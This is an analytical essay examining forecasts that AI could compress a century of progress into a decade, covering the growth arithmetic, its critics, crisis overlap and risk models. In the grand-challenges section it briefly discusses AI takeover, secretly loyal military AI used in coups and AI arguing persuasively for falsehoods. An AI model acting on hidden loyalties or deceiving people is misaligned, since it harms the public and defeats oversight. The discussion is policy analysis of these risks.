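Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Forecasts of astonishing progress help sell those shares, and some critics think warnings do too. A slowdown could also suit the company, because the leader stays ahead if everyone slows down together. Amodei presents coordination as a way for developers to gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

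Claims that readers have to take on trust call for care. In January Amodei wrote that, from inside Anthropic, he could "feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down". Outsiders cannot check that feeling, and they had not seen the unreleased models that helped produce it. His statement is some evidence, because he knows things they do not, but it would be stronger from someone with nothing to gain. His statements against his own interest deserve more trust, such as his warning that AI companies are themselves a danger and his support for higher taxes on extreme wealth.

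His interest has no bearing on whether his conclusions follow from his premises. The argument about serial experiments would be just as good or bad if a retired biologist had made it, so the fact that he runs an AI company is no reason to accept or reject it. Readers can look up when scientists discovered CRISPR and how long regulators took to approve the COVID vaccines, and judge for themselves whether these cases support a tenfold speed-up.

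An author with a stake in the subject can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every step of his argument is sound. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators with the access he proposes could check some of what the public now has to take on his word.

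## How preparedness writers derive a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse support the acceleration premise with a calculation and publish its assumptions, many of them in footnotes. They estimate how fast research done by AI would grow once it equals human research, and compare that with the growth needed for a century of progress in a decade. By their calculation, the estimated growth exceeds the required growth by so much that several of their numbers could be badly wrong without changing the answer.

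### How fast AI research effort would grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold. Each year AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and a model of a given ability costs about a tenth as much to run, so a company that spent both gains on extra copies of the same model would have 25 times as many. As an example of falling running costs, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better exam score cost about $0.04 for the same amount.

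Preparedness writers say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, because AI effort rises 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while human effort grows 4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because growth compounds. At 4% a year, human effort would take 82 years to grow 25-fold, so AI effort is growing about 82 times as fast.

The tenfold yearly fall in running costs is also less secure than it looks. To support it theoretically, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the cost of running a model of given ability roughly halves when the effective computation used in training (which counts better algorithms as extra computation) doubles. But in a footnote to this claim they derive a different rule, in which halving the running cost takes four times the training computation. By that rule, the number of copies would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. The price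 data still support the higher figure, but they compare models on a single exam, and a small, cheap model could match an older model's score without being as good at research.

The conclusion does not depend on 25-fold annual growth. In the conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger by the time AI matches human research effort, and AI does not set off a feedback loop of self-improvement. Computing power for running models still doubles every year, and better algorithms make the models 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. With the footnote's less favourable rule, it would grow about 100,000-fold. The aggressive case includes the feedback loop and keeps the 25-fold rate, which comes to a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

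### How much research a century of progress needs

Ten times as many researchers would not keep progress going ten times as fast. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out". People working at the same time also duplicate one another's work, or "step on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics, the idea production function, that includes both effects:

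growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for stepping on toes. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. They set it at 0.75, so 100 times the effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for fishing out. They set it at 2.4, so each doubling of technology makes further progress about five times as hard.

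Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers had grown roughly 20-fold since 1930 while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If research effort grows 4% a year, the equation gives long-run technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. This is the normal pace that AI is supposed to multiply by ten.

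The requirement is easiest to work out if λ is 1, because progress then depends only on the total amount of research. A century in which effort grows 4% a year adds up to about 1,260 times the research done in its first year. Fitting all of that into ten years takes an average of 126 times today's effort. If effort starts at today's level and grows steadily, it has to almost double every year and end the decade about 850 times higher. A smaller λ raises the requirement steeply:

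| λ | Speed-up from 100 times the effort | Effort needed by the end of the decade | Growth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | about 850 times today's | 2.0-fold |
| 0.75 | about 30 times | about 2,560 times | 2.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 10 times | about 25,200 times | 2.8-fold |

In general, let n be the ordinary growth rate of effort and g the faster one, both compounded continuously. For a decade to produce a century of progress, g has to satisfy (e^(10λg) − 1)/g = (e^(100λn) − 1)/n. The other exponent, β, drops out because a century's worth of discoveries makes the next one harder by the same amount however quickly they come.

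MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort must grow about 600-fold, well below the 2,560-fold that their own λ implies. In their shortcut, effort jumps 21.5-fold at the start, which makes progress ten times as fast at once, and then grows 40% a year to keep up that pace. Ten years of 40% growth raises effort 29-fold, so the total increase is about 620-fold. But a hundred years of 4% growth raises effort 50-fold, and using 50 in place of 29 gives about 1,090. The rest of the gap comes from the initial jump, since more research early in the decade means less is needed at the end. They acknowledge that the jump lowers the figure, and later they use 1,000, which they multiply by ten to allow for bottlenecks, giving 10,000.

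*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this 10,000 with a "ten billion-fold" rise in the conservative case. The figure should be ten million, as in the paper's own table, because growing fivefold a year for ten years gives about that total. The web version still contains the error. It does not overturn the result, because ten million exceeds every figure in the table above. Under the standard equation, the conservative case brings about 280 years of progress in a decade, close to the paper's "over three hundred".

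Still, the margin is smaller than it looks. Ten million is about 4,000 times 2,560, but reaching it takes only about twice as many doublings, 23 instead of 11. If AI research effort doubled half as often as in the conservative case, it would grow only just enough.

### Laboratories and waiting

The equation so far includes only thinking as research effort. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking (C) and physical work and equipment (P), so that S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The exponent 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes to labour. If AI adds thinking while laboratories stay as they are, MacAskill and Moorhouse's shortcut gives a requirement of about 7,400-fold, which is within the allowance of 10,000. With steady growth and no initial jump, the requirement is about 74,000-fold, which is well over the allowance but far below ten million.

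The form of this equation matters more than its numbers. It is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume instead that the tasks in an economy, including those that produce ideas, are "weak links". Every task is essential, and even infinite output from some tasks leaves total output finite.

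A small change in this assumption can bring the result below a century. Thinking and physical work might keep their 70:30 split but replace each other less easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. If it is 0.5 and the laboratories do not grow, unlimited thinking raises effective research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade brings less than 20 years of progress. If it is 0.8, with laboratories still fixed, the ceiling is about 120-fold and the decade brings at most 84 years. These limits hold whether AI effort grows ten million-fold or ten billion-fold.

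MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that physical experimentation would improve too. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also re-examine old data, and simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science. The rewards for running more experiments would be enormous, so people would move into that work under AI direction, and robots could take over later.

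All of this is plausible, but they do not estimate how much it would add. With an elasticity of 0.5, the physical side would have to do the work of about 70 of today's laboratory systems, on average over the decade, even if thinking were unlimited. Better experimental design might supply part of that. The rest would require a great deal of new equipment, and therefore something like the beginning of an industrial explosion.

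Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, using American data on past automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. They call the figures preliminary and one of their measurements "heroic", because it relied on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year. These forecasts conflict less with the Forethought calculation than they seem to, because they cover the gradual spread of automation, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade after AI can do almost all the thinking in research. The idea of weak links challenges the calculation more seriously, because it still applies after that point.

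Economists have not settled how much weak links would slow growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up its risks, because somebody who breaks one link can damage the whole chain.

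The wait between successive experiments, which also limits Amodei's forecast, is harder to get around than a shortage of equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it in a footnote, crediting Phil Trammell. They leave out the fishing-out effect and let the growth rate depend on the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds 2.6 percentage points to growth. A ten million-fold increase raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is above their 15% target, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if the fishing-out effect is included.

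Even this comparison is generous, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. Average growth is about 10.6%, which gives roughly 70 years of progress. The slip between ten million and ten billion matters here, because a ten billion-fold increase would give about 96 years. A reader who used the text's figure of ten billion would think the premise was almost right.

### Whether mathematics can stand in for medicine

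MacAskill and Moorhouse also use their averaging over fields to answer worries about slow experiments. The arithmetic is correct, but the fast fields would have to improve very quickly. If fields without slow experiments make up a tenth of the economy and everything else improves at the usual 1.25% a year, productivity in that tenth would have to more than double every year for ten years to bring the average up to a century's worth of progress.

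The fast tenth of the economy would also have to keep its share. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that when a product becomes much cheaper and people do not want much more of it, the industry that makes it shrinks as a share of the economy, and further improvements add less to overall growth. Farming, for example, became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of American GDP.

Preparedness writers could reply that they mean progress broadly, including theorems and ideas, and use productivity only to measure it. But then readers learn less from the phrase "a century of progress" about what would happen. The writers' grand challenges include new weapons, which depend on progress in particular fields, and a hundred years of pure mathematics would not necessarily produce any.

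### More copies and more research

The derivation also assumes that growth in computing produces growth in research, but past experience casts doubt on this. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Most of the added power sped up tasks that were no longer what limited productivity.

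MacAskill and Moorhouse would say that AI researchers are different because they can do the whole job. This reply depends heavily on what it means for AI to match human research effort. Their main text defines it as AI doing almost all the thinking that research requires, while a footnote defines it as AI contributing as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. AI could meet the second definition by being superb at some tasks and poor at others, and additional copies would then be held up by the tasks that people still had to do.

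*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this distinction in a formal model. Greater efficiency works like population growth because it supplies more AI researchers. But if their capabilities don't also improve fast enough, growth slows because humans become the limiting factor. The Forethought baseline turns all progress into extra copies, so it needs the stronger definition from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this baseline cautious because AI could also become smarter.

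The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), optimists and sceptics alike, often expected AI's ability to come up with research ideas to lag behind its ability to carry them out. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but picking out the good ones would be hard. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

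Even if AI can do the whole job, a second copy may add less than a second person, and the value of λ depends on whether it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" happens because the most able people become researchers first, so later recruits are weaker. Later copies of an AI would be no weaker than earlier ones, which would bring λ closer to 1.

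In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 post about a paper that Davidson co-wrote, Davidson's co-author imagines copying a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies would start with identical ideas, but they could retrain and diverge, and they would all be as good as she is. A commenter answers that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how many copies there are. The first few might add as much as new colleagues would, but the Forethought calculation concerns millions. Even if λ fell to 0.5, though, the conservative case would still supply about 400 times the research the standard equation requires.

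### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes a stronger claim, that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but asks why the growth should then continue. Rapid growth often levels off. He cites a 1960 model that projected an infinite world population by 2026, whereas demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

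Thorstad holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that what we know about research suggests the opposite. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

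They would also run into physical limits, such as the size of transistors, which are only about ten atoms wide. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding similarly expects that a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by computing power, but MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly avoid it by counting copies of AI systems. Twice the hardware can run twice as many copies, even if none of them is smarter.

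His arguments bear most directly on their aggressive case, which depends on the feedback loop. AI progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Most inventions fall far short of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which must have helped Xerox's engineers design its successor, but the effect died out almost at once. AI software may do better, and they cite estimates that put the return above one doubling. But in the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a corrected 90% range for one such estimate runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so the data do not rule out a loop that dies out. That fits the roughly even odds that MacAskill and Moorhouse give it.

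The conservative case has no such loop, and Thorstad distinguishes weaker economic claims from the one he criticizes. The idea production function also already assumes that discoveries get harder. But his kind of doubt could apply to one input, MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade after training runs stop growing. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate future algorithmic progress by assuming that it keeps pace with the growth of training runs. On that assumption, algorithmic progress would stop when training runs stop growing.

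If algorithmic progress did stop, AI research effort would only double each year, along with the computing power for running models. It would grow about 1,000-fold in a decade, which is enough if λ is 1 but too little if λ is 0.75. To make up the difference, algorithms would need to become only 2.5 times as efficient over the whole decade, and as much AI research effort would be available for the task as all human researchers supply today. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken the conservative case much less than slow experiments and weak links do.

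## Why faster progress might bring many crises at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with a century of inventions in a decade. Without this added claim, the forecast of faster progress could simply mean that good things arrive sooner. They do not claim that such a decade would be worse than a century at the usual pace.

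### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had come in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. (The real interval was about 2,400 days, so 240 would be closer.)

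The scenario then also speeds up political events. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles, happens in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

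This example mixes two effects. Faster invention would bring crises closer together but would not by itself make each one shorter. The missile crisis lasted 13 days because of how fast ships sailed, messages travelled and advisers argued, none of which depended on how much physicists discovered that year. If the weapons of 1962 had existed in 1928, the crisis might still have lasted 13 days.

Crises get shorter when the machines involved act faster. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another within milliseconds and briefly left parts of the market with almost no buyers. It also cites a false alarm in 1983, when an automated Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. AI-controlled weapons could leave people equally little time to respond, regardless of how quickly the weapons were developed.

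MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second version of the thought experiment that avoids this problem. Technology develops exactly as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People have a tenth of the usual time to notice an invention, argue about it and pass laws on it.

Asymmetric acceleration means that technology speeds up while some other things do not. This has the same effect as slowing those other things down. People cannot learn or talk ten times as fast, and elections and treaty conferences still follow their usual schedules. Societies also learn to govern an invention by seeing what goes wrong, which can take a generation.

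Digital technology already changes faster than laws and social norms, a milder form of asymmetric acceleration that policy scholars call a "pacing problem". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that institutions could get worse as well as fall behind, because rapid change might briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to capture the bodies meant to restrain them.

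### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes. By the definition in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a development qualifies if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate, painless human extinction and an ideal civilisation. Nobody could measure that, but the definition includes problems humanity would survive, such as a technology that let a dictatorship keep 1% of all resources forever.

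Their list has ten entries. They say little about AI takeover because other writers have covered it at length. Two more entries are abundance, where the challenge is to share great wealth well, and "unknown unknowns". The other seven arise in roughly three ways:

| How the problem arises | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People can make something new | Destructive technologies; digital minds | Engineered diseases; AI systems that may be conscious |
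| Somebody gets ahead of everyone else | Concentration of power; claims on space resources; competitive pressure | A robot army loyal to one person; a company that takes the best sites on the moon; countries that skip safety measures to grow faster |
| Society becomes less able to correct its mistakes | Lock-in; damaged public reasoning | Treaties that machines enforce forever; AI that argues convincingly for falsehoods |

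Drone swarms are one of the destructive technologies. Engineers can already build flying drones the size of a bumblebee, and one the size of a large beetle could carry a battery and a small amount of explosive or poison. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build them in secret. They allow 16 cubic centimetres for each drone, but the dimensions they give (4 × 4 × 2 cm) come to 32, so their ten billion drones would need about one and a quarter hangars. This correction does little to reduce the concern.

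The drones would also have to reach people and find them, though, which is harder than storing them. Cost is more worrying, because a swarm is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. At the usual pace of progress, a few small attacks might give defenders years of warning. In a compressed decade, AI might design a defence as quickly as the weapon, but somebody would still have to build it and install it in every city.

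The first country or company to reach the resources in space could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and some materials that are scarce here are plentiful in asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such growth to the expansion of Russia, which had better weapons than its neighbours and increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land.

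Later work at Forethought makes this outcome look less likely. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about a 5% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage, and about an 85% chance that it gives a big lead that others could still make up.

Damage to public reasoning would make other problems harder to handle. AI could argue for a false claim as skilfully as the best lawyers and lobbyists, and tailor the argument to each listener. Some people would believe it, and others might become so suspicious that they ignored good advice too, just when governments needed AI advisers to keep up with events. An adviser can earn trust through a long record of correct forecasts, but a compressed decade leaves little time to build that record.

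MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve public reasoning overall. In one experiment, short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only one of these challenges that needs work now. They argue that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while one that does what people want can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They think it makes little sense to search by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later too. But they give several reasons not to put off all the other challenges.

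Some challenges come too early for superintelligence to help with them. AI of only moderate ability might help a general or the head of an AI company seize a country. A superintelligence that came later would probably take orders from whoever had seized power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI takeover, because a human plotter starts with money, staff and authority.

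Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed this argument a month later in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They warn of the secretly loyal military AI that Karnofsky described, and of two other risks. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them, leaving nobody to refuse an order, or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. They recommend that developers check their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers.

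Other chances to act may disappear. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and early rules can last. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by around 2027. Some preparations also take years, however capable AI is. Treaties take time to negotiate, and the politicians in office when superintelligence arrives will have won their elections earlier and will rely largely on what they already know.

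Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both promise that whoever builds superintelligence first will leave the other its sovereignty and a fair share of the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to most governments than a 20% chance of having them all, because the first fifth would meet most of their needs. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to offer the deal.

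The argument about early challenges seems the most secure, because it needs only AI good enough to help a plotter. The argument about time lags depends on the same asymmetry as the thought experiment. If AI made diplomacy ten times as fast, ten years of work on space law could be postponed and then done in one, unless somebody had already claimed the resources. The promise between rivals works only if it still binds the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible and suggest that AI could help, so the solution would depend partly on AI.

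Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, objected in the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI takeover outweighs everything else on the paper's list. He thinks takeover is about 90% likely if anyone builds superintelligence, and that nobody has shown control to be possible even in principle. Moorhouse replied that a danger does not deserve all the effort just because it would ruin everything. He gave the analogy that a car crash on the way to the ceremony would spoil a wedding, but couples do not spend their whole budget on car safety.

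He also gave a numerical example, in which one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%. If both kinds of work are equally easy and equally neglected, the first person should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. But the other challenges matter only if humans stay in control, which the first person gives a 40% chance and the second 99%, so the first should value work on those challenges about 0.4 times as highly as the second does. For Colbourn, who puts the chance of takeover at 90%, that figure falls to about 0.1. Colbourn answered that even this was too high, because the only remedy he believes in is not building superintelligence, which would make most of the other preparation unnecessary.

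His conclusion follows from his estimate, so the dispute is about how likely takeover is. Moorhouse conceded that the paper could have said more about pausing. The two also argued over a suggestion in the paper to slow the peak of the explosion by starting it earlier and spreading it over more years. Colbourn called this "terrible and reckless", because nobody knows exactly when AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally made this rapid self-improvement start sooner or become more likely.

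### How many crises at once

The average number of crises under way at once is the number that start each year multiplied by the years each takes to resolve. Suppose technology causes twenty crises a century and each takes two years to resolve. Then 0.2 start each year, and on average 0.4 are under way at once. If they start ten times as often, the average rises to 4. If people also resolve each one ten times as fast, it falls back to 0.4.

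The table also gives cases in between. Its last column assumes that crises start at random and independently of one another.

| New crises a year | Time to handle each | Average number under way | Share of time with two or more under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary pace) | 2 years | 0.4 | 6% |
| 2 (tenfold pace) | 2 years | 4 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 | 59% |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 2.4 months | 0.4 | 6% |

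Even a government that learned to handle crises twice as fast would still face two at a time on average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about the objection that institutions will adapt. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed good safety rules, which shows that institutions can adapt but not that they will adapt fast enough.

The calculation optimistically assumes that a crisis takes no longer to resolve when others are under way. If the same small group of leaders has to deal with crises one at a time, it resolves only five of the twenty that arrive in the decade. The group would have to work more than four times as fast as before to stop the backlog from growing indefinitely.

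In other respects the calculation is pessimistic. Not every crisis comes from technology. The missile crisis required the Cold War as well as nuclear weapons. If technology caused only half of the twenty crises, and the others kept coming at their old pace, there would be 1.1 new crises a year and an average of 2.2 under way. The number also depends on which fields speed up. Many of the grand challenges would start at different times. Self-replicating factories in space need a large robot industry, so they would probably come years after the first persuasive AI, when governments might have better advisers.

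The challenges may also begin before the explosion. *Preparing despite uncertainty: the grand challenges of AI*, a reply to the paper, argues that they will appear in weaker but still dangerous forms even if AGI does not arrive this decade. If so, these early versions would give institutions some practice, but could also weaken them if handled badly.

Some of these overlapping crises would make one another worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging all AGI development into one project, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but put enormous power in a few hands. Similarly, giving AI systems legal rights might make them less inclined to rebel, but could also rule out some methods of keeping them under control.

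Solving one problem can also make others easier to solve. If AI improves public reasoning, leaders will probably make fewer mistakes about weapons and space law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how weakness in one area can create vulnerabilities in others, and how measures that make society more resilient can reinforce one another.

### Whether institutions could keep up

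The main question is therefore how much AI could speed up the handling of crises. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, another 2025 paper listed by Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up the development of AI that improves judgement, helps groups cooperate or counters particular dangers. They think even a small head start for such tools could be decisive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early detection of biological threats, faster development of treatments, and cheaper monitoring of whether people follow rules.

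Governments can also do some of this work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British officials in sensitive posts could not easily use the best publicly available AI models, and suggested changing the rules on access before a crisis. They also suggested agreeing on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that leaders would not spend the first months arguing about whether it had begun.

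But the slowest part of the work limits how quickly each crisis can be resolved. Suppose AI makes three-quarters of the work on each two-year crisis ten times as fast, while the rest, such as debates and votes, still takes people six months. Each crisis then takes nearly eight months, and on average 1.3 are under way at once. Even if AI did its share instantly, the average would not fall below 1.

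Economists make the same argument about slow experiments in science. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI labour to get around most of the bottlenecks in laboratories, but they expect those in government to hold. These views are consistent because people may insist on making political decisions themselves, whereas few care whether a human or a robot fills a test tube. The delay is therefore partly a choice. Governments could hand more of their decisions to AI, but they would then face another challenge on the list, in which people gradually give up control to systems more competent than they are.

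### Whether speed could make the world safer

Faster progress might instead reduce the total danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from living with a given level of technology, such as nuclear weapons with no good defence against them. Transition risk comes from developing something new, for example through a dangerous experiment.

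State risk adds up over time, so it helps to get through a dangerous stage quickly. If the stage lasts a hundred years and carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 9.5%. If the world gets through it in ten years at the same annual risk, the total is about 1%. The annual risk would have to rise about tenfold before the faster route became as dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the annual risk significantly, which could happen even if the total risk fell.

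Wealth could also reduce risk. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution often does when a country develops. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how Aschenbrenner used this idea in an earlier model to support faster growth. In that model, faster growth raises the annual danger but leaves fewer dangerous years before a society is rich enough to put safety first.

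However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result holds only when everything that affects risk speeds up equally. They give an example of asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but safety measures do not. Let the annual risk at time t be A × x, where A = (1 + t)ᵏ is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)⁻² falls as safety measures improve, regardless of what happens to technology. If k is 0.5, the risks over all future time add up to 2, which leaves a survival chance of e⁻², or about 14%. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, the sum is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain.

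The case for speed is also weaker for transition risk. If the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but if simultaneous experiments make one another more dangerous, speed adds risk. The argument about overlapping crises assumes the second case. In the worked example, crises arrive ten times as fast but take just as long to handle, so ten times as many are under way at any moment. The number of pairs rises with the square of the number of crises, so there are a hundred times as many overlapping pairs at any moment. Because this lasts a decade instead of a century, the total overlap is ten times as large.

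Suppose that a century at the ordinary pace carries a 10% state risk and a 1% transition risk. If the transition risk comes entirely from such pairs, compressing the century into a decade cuts the state risk to about 1% and raises the transition risk to about 10%, so the total hardly changes. Compression would increase the total if the transition risk started higher, and reduce it if the transition risk started lower. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

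In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. The business writer Web Smith goes much further in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concluding that danger "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Yet he also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. A risk-minimising rate above zero is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives little reason to prefer a tenfold speed-up to a threefold one.

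The benefit from wealth might also come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress to eventually more than double average incomes, but they say in a footnote that the progress may take longer than the decade to spread through the economy. New weapons could arrive before most people felt richer. In the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse thought it plausible that AI would create a lot of wealth before it became very dangerous, but less likely if AI rapidly improved itself.

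Rivalry could cancel the benefit. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, however rich they are. Companies behave similarly in the model that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Once the market is large enough, firms in the model race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. A richer world offers a larger market, so more wealth could make the race worse.

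## The national-security case for a government-led AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the model of growth and risk with Trammell, also wrote the best-known argument that governments should treat rapid AI progress as a military matter. A former safety researcher at OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. He argues that AI will soon do AI research and make years of progress in months, and that the first country to reach that point will gain a decisive military lead. He also argues that private companies cannot protect such a technology from foreign spies, so the US government will have to take charge of it.

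### A decade of AI progress in a year

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make AI training about three times as efficient each year, or about 100,000 times as efficient over a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make a decade of that progress in a year or less.

He estimates the number of these researchers from the chips he expected AI companies to own by 2027, equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia's A100s. An A100 costs about a dollar an hour, and at OpenAI's prices in 2024 a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips together could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of about 170 million people. He rounds this up to 200 million and sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading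 AI company at the time.

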